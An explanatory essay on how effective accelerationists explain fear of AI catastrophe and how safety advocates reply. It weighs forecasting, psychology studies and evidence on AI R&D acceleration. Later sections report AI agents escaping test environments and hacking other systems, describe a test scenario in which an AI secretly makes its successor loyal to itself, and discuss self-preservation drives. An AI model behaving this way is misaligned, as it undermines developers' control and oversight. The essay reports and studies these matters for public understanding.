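# How effective accelerationists explain fear of AI catastrophe, and how safety advocates reply

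## What is effective accelerationism, and whom does it call doomers and decels?

Effective accelerationism, written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence. A handful of pseudonymous Twitter users started it in the spring of 2022. The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk.

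Effective accelerationists (e/acc) and safety advocates disagree mainly about AI risk. Safety advocates argue that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they call for precautions. Most people in e/acc think such a catastrophe very unlikely, and they explain other people's belief in it with three charges: the believers are afraid, their pessimism harms civilization, and their warnings win them status or power. E/acc makes these charges against people it calls "doomers" and "decels", and how well the charges fit depends a good deal on who those people are.

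### How the movement began

On 31 May 2022 a user named jayden announced, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and tagged Beff Jezos and two other accounts, bayeslord and swarthy. *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, preserves the post. The same day, Swarthy published a Substack newsletter that first defined e/acc as a set of ideas and practices for making the "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, so that consciousness could flourish. Technocapital is the combination of technology and market forces, which Swarthy thought nobody could stop.

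The newsletter is more sober about danger than the movement's later reputation would suggest. Swarthy conceded that as technology advances "it becomes easier to extinguish all conscious life in our corner of the universe", and answered only that stalling progress has risks too. Bayeslord, in a tweet that Swarthy reproduced, admitted to being "a bit apprehensive" and to understanding why other people were, but thought progress was not slowing down. Beff Jezos was more combative, writing on 1 June that engineers had had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" who wanted to be the gatekeepers of AI. The movement therefore accused its opponents of seeking power from the start, and the accusation that they were afraid developed later.

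Beff Jezos and bayeslord published the nearest thing to a founding document, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. Much of it argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours growth, and the rest is mostly about government. They argue that a civilization adapts best when many firms and ideas compete, and that central planners fail because they can't see enough of a complex society or model what they do see. They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. Jezos considers himself a post-humanist and expects that minds will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

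The text spends only a few lines on opponents. It argues that leaving the market to find uses for a new technology would be "much better than fear-mongering". It also argues that over-regulation slows progress, and contrasts this position with the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, and EA is effective altruism). It then gives a short list of replies to "AGI alarmists". The most memorable is that humans would never have emerged if every species in our evolutionary tree had been "scared of evolutionary forks from itself".

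That is a claim about what is worth wanting. It doesn't explain why anyone fears AI or give a reason to think the fear is mistaken, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect AI to kill everyone. The 2022 notes use the language of fear as a taunt, without a psychological theory to explain the fear, and never use the words "doomer" or "decel".

### Investors, Forbes and Fridman

In 2023 the label spread to wealthy people in the technology industry. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and several company founders among those it attracted. Some added "e/acc" to their online names. Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October and, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration*, named Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism.

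The investors' version of e/acc was milder than the founders'. Tan objected when critics tied e/acc to the older accelerationism of the philosopher Nick Land, who treats capitalism as a force that remakes society whether people like it or not. In a tweet that Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) reproduces, Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and described e/acc as nonpartisan technological optimism in pursuit of human abundance, with no mention of leaving biology behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes on AI and is one of e/acc's sharpest critics, accepted that the two versions differ. Citing surveys, he estimated that perhaps 15 percent of self-described e/acc users would be content to see AI replace humanity.

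On 1 December 2023 the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White revealed that Verdon ran the Beff Jezos account, which had about 67,000 followers by Studio Dirt's count. Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest. The next day Pirate Wires (2023), a publication friendly to the movement, attacked the article as a "dox", meaning that it exposed a person's private identity against their wishes. Mowshowitz also condemned it. Verdon acknowledged the account and began to argue under his own name.

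He did so at greatest length later that month with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* includes a psychological explanation of the fear, which the 2022 notes lacked. Verdon told Fridman that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures, that a "doom mindset" helps to bring about what it predicts, and that the mindset may serve large AI companies that want rules to shut out competitors. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Verdon said "We almost lost OpenAI" and blamed the episode on the ideology he was attacking.

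### Who gets called a doomer or a decel

"Doomer" is older than e/acc. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about oil depletion used it for those who expected industrial society to collapse, and it later came to describe climate pessimists too. In arguments about AI, it is a usually hostile term for someone who thinks AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist", which Fortune (2023) explained as e/acc's term for anyone it thinks is hindering progress, especially people who want to slow AI for safety's sake.

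"Doomer" describes what a person expects from AI and "decel" describes what they want done about it, so a person can fit one label without fitting the other. Someone can think catastrophe is quite likely and build AI anyway because they believe others would build it worse. Someone else might put the chance at one percent and consider that enough reason to slow down.

Some of the people called doomers or decels want to halt work on more powerful AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not comply. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed it.

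Others want rules. Fridman read Verdon four proposals from a paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers:

- independent auditors should have access to AI laboratories
- companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety
- companies should have to take safety measures when they find dangerous capabilities in a model
- companies should be liable for foreseeable harms

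Verdon's answer was milder than his vocabulary suggests. He had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected outside auditors to appear because customers would demand them, and he called the spending figure arbitrary. He mainly objected to government and the largest companies writing the rules together. On liability and auditing, at least, he and these particular "doomers" differ over who should do the enforcing.

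Some companies warn about AI while building it. In May 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", and all three companies went on making more powerful models. In an essay in The New Atlantis, Asparouhova treats this as what e/acc is really reacting to. Inventors usually champion their inventions until the public catches up, but AI engineers were worrying about their own work before it had done any demonstrable harm.

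Musk's case shows how loosely effective accelerationists apply these labels. He had warned about AI for years and signed the pause letter, yet he founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. When Fridman asked whether admiring Musk was a contradiction, Verdon said "somewhat", then advised people to look at actions as well as words, and said he was "very aligned" with Musk on keeping AI companies in competition. That is a fair way to judge Musk, but by the same standard the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI would not be decels either.

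### Is "decel" accurate?

Effective accelerationists use "decel" to describe a general attitude to the future. Verdon described to Fridman a "decel mind virus complex", a pattern he thinks many ideologies share. He linked the wish to slow AI to the degrowth movement and to the German greens whose campaigns helped close nuclear power stations.

Mowshowitz replied in December 2023 that this misdescribes the people who worry about extinction from AI. Almost all those he knew of, he wrote, were in the 99th percentile of support for nuclear power and keen on most other technologies. In his view, they were natural allies of the accelerationists but had noticed a problem with one invention. If he is right, the comparison with Germany fails, because the supposed decels would have kept the reactors open.

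His percentiles are an impression, not survey results, and they describe the rationalist and EA communities that worried about AI before most people did. The description is hard to dispute for those communities, but it fits the wider coalition less well. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people from outside the AI safety world joined in, such as Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for criticizing social media. These newcomers may not all support nuclear power.

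But "decel" is accurate for some people if it refers only to advanced AI. PauseAI, a campaign group started in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the danger since the 2000s, want governments to agree to ban building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, while no one knows how to control it. The pause and ban camps still had these aims in 2026. Their supporters openly want AI development to slow down or stop, though they would leave narrower AI systems alone and don't oppose rockets or vaccines.

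Whether "decel" fits people who want regulation depends on whether one judges them by their aims or by the effects of their proposals. Bengio and Hinton's proposals would allow development to continue. Verdon would say that the effects matter more. He told Fridman that requiring hobbyists to register their hardware with the government would drive away people who might later make important discoveries, including discoveries about safety. That is a reasonable argument against a particular rule, but it does not show that the rule's supporters dislike progress, which is what "decel" implies. The word is wrong for companies that warn about AI while racing to build it.

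Verdon more or less admits that he wasn't aiming for precision. He told Fridman that e/acc was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that the two sides could then talk and find an optimum together. Mowshowitz thought the tactic would backfire. He argued that outside Silicon Valley, a contest of "e/acc versus decel" would pit the movement against a public much less fond of technology than the people it was insulting. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein had made a similar point that October, arguing in a passage Fortune quotes that contempt for so much of society turns people against growth and so slows it.

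### Buterin's d/acc

Four days before the Forbes article, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the essay "My techno-optimism", which fits neither label. He named his position d/acc. Unchained reports that the "d" stands for "defensive", or perhaps "decentralized" or "differential". Buterin wants faster progress, but first in technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them, such as better defences against pandemics and software that is hard to hack.

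Vitalik Buterin was an accelerationist in the ordinary sense who took the risk of catastrophe seriously. He shares e/acc's enthusiasm for technology and its suspicion of central control, but he considers AI fundamentally different from earlier inventions and deserving of special caution, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik's latest blog post elaborates on his views regarding technological optimism* (2023). He also complained that both camps had too many plans for saving the world that relied on giving a small group "extreme and opaque power". In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) noted that Buterin's essay could not be reduced to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

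Safety advocates can fairly point out that his reassuring examples, including smog and ozone depletion, are problems that did their damage slowly and left decades for a remedy. If humanity can't recover from the first AI disaster, a defence developed afterwards would be no use.

Verdon himself brought up d/acc, in friendly terms, when he spoke to Fridman. He counted it among the more serious "forks" of his own movement, a software term for a copy that develops separately, and said it sought a middle ground between e/acc on one side and EA and AI safety on the other. He added that "the real optimum is always somewhere in the middle", and that e/acc pushed towards one end because the other had been taking over Silicon Valley. Bayeslord had also insisted that e/acc valued work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend, while wanting "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to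 lose". In their calmer moments, then, the founders take positions close to the centre, and their stated views only partly support the division that "doomer" and "decel" imply.

In 2026 Verdon and Buterin debated in person on the a16z crypto show, in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Andreessen's investment firm, which owns the show, reissued the debate that April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) and introduced Verdon as the head of his hardware company, Extropic. E/acc never had a formal organization, so it is hard to say how much of a movement still stands behind him. Some safety advocates suspect that it survives mostly because journalists need someone to represent the other side. Its vocabulary is certainly still in use, and no longer only against its first targets. A 404 Media headline about the technology industry's disappointments calls Donald Trump a "decel".

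## Do fear and temperament inflate estimates of AI catastrophe?

In December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon for his p(doom), the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Verdon declined to give one, and his reasons are the fullest statement of the charge that doomers are simply afraid.

In rough outline, the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript argues that fear and temperament do inflate estimates of AI catastrophe. On this account, estimating the chance properly would require weighing every possible future by its likelihood, which nobody can do. The futures people do imagine are a skewed sample, because evolution favoured ancestors who pictured frightening ones. The sample is most skewed among people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. They imagine "negative futures where everything goes wrong all day every day" and believe they are being objective.

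Verdon then added two arguments that don't depend on psychology. He said no one could calculate such a probability because society is a chaotic system. He also said that when he asks doomers to list the events that would lead to extinction, with a probability for each, he usually finds a step that is physically impossible or very unlikely. He finished with "fear is the mind killer", a line from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people have outlawed thinking machines.

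By 2026 Verdon was blunter about the psychology. He told the physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts the podcast Manifold, that when a worried doomer approaches him at a party, he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. He meant it as a joke, but when Hsu said that most of them do, Verdon agreed. Later in the conversation he said, more kindly, that doomers are anxious and want protection from the worst outcomes, while effective accelerationists are curious and look for the best ones.

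### What a biased imagination does to an estimate

The mechanism Verdon describes could more than triple someone's p(doom). Suppose that 5 percent of possible futures are catastrophic, and that a forecaster estimates the risk by imagining futures and counting the bad ones. If catastrophes come to mind four times as readily as other futures, the forecaster will imagine 20 catastrophes for every 95 other futures and put the risk at 20/115, or about 17 percent.

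Temperament could also lower estimates. A forecaster who notices catastrophes only a quarter as readily will arrive at about 1.3 percent. Verdon told Hsu that he had to be a "slightly insane optimist" to start his chip company, and most founders probably need some of the same optimism. If temperament distorts estimates, then founders' estimates need correcting too, by raising them.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

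Judging a claim false because of how people came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. Someone terrified of flying may still be right that the engine is on fire. Verdon's evolutionary explanation for fear of AI is not, by itself, evidence about how dangerous AI is.

But the origin of a belief does matter when the only evidence for it is someone's word. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever anyone makes toast gives little reason to think the house is on fire, and no reason to think it is safe. Someone who hears it should believe what they would have believed without it, and then perhaps check for a fire.

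Verdon is right to be unimpressed by bare p(doom) numbers, since many rest only on personal say-so. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people at a Harvard event put the risk at 50.5 percent on average beforehand and 56.9 percent afterwards. They had chosen to attend, and their average confidence in their first answers was 2.7 on a scale of 1 to 5. People who give such numbers may not even have the same outcome in mind. Jesse Hoogland, a safety researcher, described doom on another episode of Manifold as an "ineffable bad feeling" that covers everything from extinction to a world where perhaps only the Amish remain.

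Discounting a nervous person's estimate of the risk doesn't justify discounting their arguments, because anyone can check those. For example, safety advocates argue that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, an idea they call instrumental convergence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky anticipated this dispute in his 2008 chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. The chapter lists errors that lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, and ends by warning against using the list to attack opponents. Yudkowsky pointed out that any uncomfortable truth will resemble some known bias, so a critic should show that the other person has the facts wrong before explaining why, whereas Verdon mostly starts with the explanation.

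### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is *d*, then after time *t* it is about *d* × e^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby paths separate. Even data that makes the initial error ten times smaller extends the useful forecast by only a fixed amount of time. This is why weather forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks. Verdon thinks civilization is at least as hard to forecast, and he added that anyone who could do it would be rich from trading stocks.

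If the system is too chaotic to forecast, as Verdon thinks, nobody can say that the risk is low. Yet he makes confident forecasts himself. In the same answer, he said that tyranny through concentrated AI has "a much higher likelihood in my Bayesian inference" than the doomers' scenarios, a comparison that requires some estimate of both. He had told Fridman earlier that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". In 2026 he told Hsu that he could "pretty much guarantee" that over-centralizing AI would put self-interested people in charge.

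Verdon's best reply is that aggregates can be predictable even when individual paths are not. Physicists can't follow a single molecule in a gas, but they can predict the gas's pressure very well. Verdon forecasts aggregate growth and allows for "fluctuations" along the way. For tyranny, he can point to many historical examples of people abusing too much power.

This is a good reply, but safety advocates can use it too. Yudkowsky has long argued that you can't predict a much stronger chess player's moves but can predict that you will lose. He thinks the same is true of a contest with a superintelligence. He may be wrong about that, but not because chaotic systems are hard to predict.

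Verdon told Fridman that the world will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth", which need not include human beings. If machines replaced humanity and filled the galaxy, both his forecast and the doomers' would have come true.

Fridman raised a very similar objection, citing the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection favours AIs over people. Verdon answered that people run only the AIs that are useful to them, and that this selection will tame AIs, much as breeding turned wolves into dogs. His argument is about AI rather than temperament, but it assumes that people will keep doing the selecting, which the two sides dispute.

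### Counting the links

Verdon's demand for a chain of events is fair, because a story can sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If each of five steps has a 50 percent chance, given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 3 percent chance. At 80 percent per step, the whole story has about a 33 percent chance, so a fairly modest disagreement about each step becomes a tenfold disagreement about the conclusion.

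At least one safety advocate had met Verdon's demand before he made it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) divided the danger into six steps, from the feasibility of building capable, goal-directed AI to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He assigned them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about a 5 percent chance that all six happen by 2070. He later raised that estimate to more than 10 percent. Each of these figures is open to dispute, but none of the steps would violate a law of physics.

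Yudkowsky's chapter gives Verdon some support here. It cites an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about the break alone, though adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. Vivid stories about AI could mislead people in the same way.

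The chapter also describes the opposite mistake, in which people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Three independent routes to catastrophe at 3 percent each give a total of about 9 percent (1 − 0.97³), so a critic who finds a flaw in one route has answered only that one. The routes may share causes, in which case the total is between 3 and 9 percent.

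Breaking a prediction into a chain of steps can also mislead sceptics, by making an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump won. Surviving the early stages was evidence that he would survive the later ones, and Silver didn't raise the later odds to account for this. The same may be true of AI, since a system that manages to deceive the people testing it is more likely to be one they can't control.

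### What psychologists have measured

Verdon's claim that bad possibilities grab attention has good support. Stuart Soroka and colleagues measured the heart rate and skin conductance of 1,156 people in 17 countries as they watched news videos (*Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, 2019). On average, participants reacted more strongly to the negative stories, though individuals varied a great deal.

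Reacting strongly to bad news is different from expecting bad things to happen, and the classic study of expectations found that people are too optimistic. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their chances of 42 events with their classmates' chances. They thought they were more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Yudkowsky's chapter cites research showing that people living on flood plains prepare for floods as large as those they remember and neglect larger ones. People have no past human extinction to remember, so they may neglect that risk too. Evolution may well have made people too afraid of snakes and strangers, but it is much less clear that it made them too afraid of something that has never happened.

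Neuroticism is weakly associated with a dislike of AI. *GAAIS-J*, a 2025 study of attitudes to generative AI in Japan, found that neuroticism had a correlation of −0.17 with positive attitudes and 0.14 with negative ones. Squaring these figures shows that neuroticism accounts for about 2 or 3 percent of the variation in attitudes. Openness to experience had a stronger correlation with positive attitudes, at 0.30, so Verdon's claim that enthusiasts are curious may be closer to the truth than his claim that critics are anxious.

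Two studies of health care students link neuroticism to wariness of AI. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* (2026), more neurotic Chinese medical students worried slightly more about privacy and data security. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* found more negative attitudes among more neurotic students, but also among more agreeable and more conscientious ones. The finding on agreeableness and conscientiousness is the reverse of the Japanese result, so the overall link between personality and attitudes to AI is far from settled.

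None of this is about extinction. A person can dislike AI because of privacy or jobs without thinking about the end of the world, and most people's worries seem to be everyday ones. In the experiments behind *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), participants consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to cause them. Reading about existential risk made them more aware of catastrophic risks without making them less worried about immediate harms.

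To support Verdon's diagnosis, researchers would have to show that neurotic people estimate a higher probability of extinction than calmer people who know the same facts, and that prominent safety advocates are unusually neurotic. None of these studies tested either claim, and Verdon cites no measurements of his own.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers a different explanation for the spread of opinion. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group thinks of AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expects advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with drives towards self-preservation and control.

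The two groups also differed in what they knew. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Of those who knew the idea of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not having read the safety literature. This explanation is convenient for safety advocates, but the survey can't establish it, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

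In the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts, including a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The dramatic text changed opinions no more than the magazine article did. If fear were driving the experts' estimates, one might expect the dramatic text to have had a larger effect, though the sample was small and experts may be harder to frighten than other people.

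Worry is also too common among researchers for neuroticism to be a very plausible explanation. Field cites an earlier survey of thousands of machine learning authors, run by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 percent gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. It seems unlikely that so many unusually anxious people would have chosen to work in this field.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to try to settle their disagreement by argument. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. After long exposure to each other's views, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The institute had picked people who strongly disagreed, so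 the gap is wider than it would be among experts generally.

In the model above, a biased imagination multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a fixed factor. For this bias alone to explain the gap between 0.12 percent and 20 percent, the concerned group would have to notice catastrophic futures about 200 times as readily as the sceptics. A difference in temperament might explain part of the gap, but it seems much more likely that the two groups hold different views about what AI is and how to reason about something new. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* similarly explains the disagreement in the institute's earlier and larger 2022 contest by saying that one side reasoned from what is special about AI and the other from how rarely any technology has caused a catastrophe.

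According to the same guide, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term AI progress, and that the superforecasters, the calmer group, had given only a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. Being wrong about benchmarks doesn't make them wrong about extinction, but it does suggest that calm forecasters aren't necessarily accurate.

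### Two links in 2026

Verdon told Fridman that he doubted a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can keep up. He expected "one big exponential", which has a constant doubling time, rather than hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last.

In November 2026 the research organization METR published the best outside evidence so far, after spending 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the current speed-up. The twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration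 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the case.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, the figure rises to around ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. If the effect compounds, a naive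 extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The word "naive" matters because a company that doubles its pace once and then holds it is still on an exponential, only a steeper one, which is consistent with Verdon's model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which may be a single jump. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. Anyone who gave a fast takeoff a very low probability in 2023 should give it a higher one now.

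Fast progress is only one step in the argument for catastrophe, but some people move from it to the conclusion very quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that if AI soon begins to improve itself without much human help, the likely result is that everyone dies. METR made a much narrower judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

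Estimates of catastrophe also depend on whether AI systems will do harmful things that nobody asked for. Verdon told Hsu that doomers project human greed and aggression onto machines that currently have "little to no interest in self-persistence". But according to Reuters (December 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

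Verdon could still be right about self-persistence, since an agent may break into a computer to finish a task without any interest in its own survival. But the doomers' argument requires a machine that will cross limits its developers meant it to respect, whether or not it wants to survive. After these incidents, that behavior no longer belongs among the "Sci-Fi based priors" Verdon complained about to Fridman. The argument also requires that such a system could keep people from stopping it, and the incidents don't show whether it could.

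## Can pessimism about AI bring about the harm it predicts?

Some beliefs help make themselves true. The sociologist Robert Merton called them self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, and his best-known example was a bank run. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Effective accelerationists prefer the word "hyperstition", which Nick Land and his circle at the University of Warwick coined in the 1990s for ideas, often fictional, that make themselves real.

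The charge that pessimism harms civilization rests on the idea that believing in a bad future makes it likelier. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon gave this as his reason for calling the "doom mindset" a "fundamentally destructive force in the universe". He recalled that around the start of 2022, algorithms were amplifying the spread of gloom about technology. He reasoned that belief in a good future should likewise make it likelier, so he set out to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". He wanted the movement to have many variants so that it would be "very hard to pinpoint and stop", and to compete with what he calls the "decel mind virus complex".

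By July 2026, when Manifold released his interview with Steve Hsu, he had a fuller theory. He argues that the brain predicts the world and then steers the world towards its predictions, an idea he takes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He therefore advises doomers to stop thinking about doom, which he says would make it much less likely. In one example he gave Hsu, people obsessed with dangerous viruses study them, and one leaks from a laboratory. In another, an AI company obsessed with cyberattacks trains a model to carry them out and gets into trouble with the government. He also said that people who want to bomb data centers are "actually hyperstitioning a war between man and machine", because they will give machines a reason to fight if machines ever come to care about their own survival.

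In each of these examples, the harm comes from what people do because of the belief. Worrying about viruses, for instance, can cause an escape only if it leads somebody to grow one. So the charge depends on what pessimism about AI leads people to do. It could discourage them from building things, draw ambitious people into the race to build AI, or fill the text that AI systems learn from with stories about hostile machines.

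### Discouraging builders

Verdon told the documentary maker John Greer, who joined the Manifold interview, that former doomers often write to him. He said they had been depressed, and that after discovering e/acc some started companies instead of joining AI safety laboratories. This is believable, since someone who expects the world to end in five years has little reason to start a ten-year project.

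But discouragement leads to stagnation, which isn't what doomers predict. If pessimism makes people build less AI, the predicted catastrophe becomes less likely.

Verdon replies that stagnation can be deadly too. He asked Hsu to imagine two Earths, one that keeps accelerating and one that authoritarian decels have frozen, and to suppose that only the first can deflect an incoming asteroid. The asteroid is a weak example. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the risk from AI more than a thousand times higher. A permanent halt would eventually leave humanity exposed, but even PauseAI doesn't ask for that.

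His argument about medicine is better. If slowing AI down delays a cure by ten years, the people who needed it during those years will die, whether or not the doomers are right about extinction.

### Drawing people into the race

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had by then been warning about AI for about two decades. *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, links to Altman's post as one example.

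When Greer raised this, Verdon agreed with Altman. He said the doomers had described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of the laboratories saw an enormously valuable product in it, and then recruited clever believers to build it. He gave the doomers some credit, saying they "sort of spawned the current market cycle". Greer mentioned that some people in Berkeley now regretfully say much the same about themselves.

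This is the best evidence for the charge. Altman may have been teasing, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it, but his account of the history is broadly right. Fear was also a direct motive for some founders. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he feared what Google would do with AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Each company added a competitor to the race its founders were worried about.

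Still, pessimism probably didn't attract most of the money. Doomers argue that machines far more capable than people are possible, and that building them would probably be a disaster. Investors can act on the first claim and ignore the second, and effective accelerationists spread the first at least as enthusiastically as doomers do. It is also unclear how much the warnings changed. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, and somebody would have tried to scale them up anyway, so the warnings more likely made the race start sooner than caused it.

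The charge is also odd coming from Verdon, who wants AI sooner. Speeding up AI is harmful only if rapid development is dangerous, and he thinks the doomers are wrong about that.

### Stories in the training data

Language models learn from internet text, which includes decades of fiction about murderous computers and much research on how AI might deceive people. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alexander Turner (2025) argued that a model trained to predict such text is more likely to adopt bad goals itself, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

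In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with text about evil robots and similar subjects. The last two got ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

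The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Some scenarios came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

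| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports Verdon, since removing internet text about AI made the model behave better. But the filter also removed cheerful and neutral discussion of AI, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to removing pessimism. The third row tests pessimistic stories more directly, and the effect was small. The researchers wrote an average of 2,780 documents about misbehaving AI for each article question, which raised misaligned choices by six points on those questions but not at all on the others. Random guessing would produce misaligned choices 50 percent of the time, and the first and third models were not far from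 that on the article questions.

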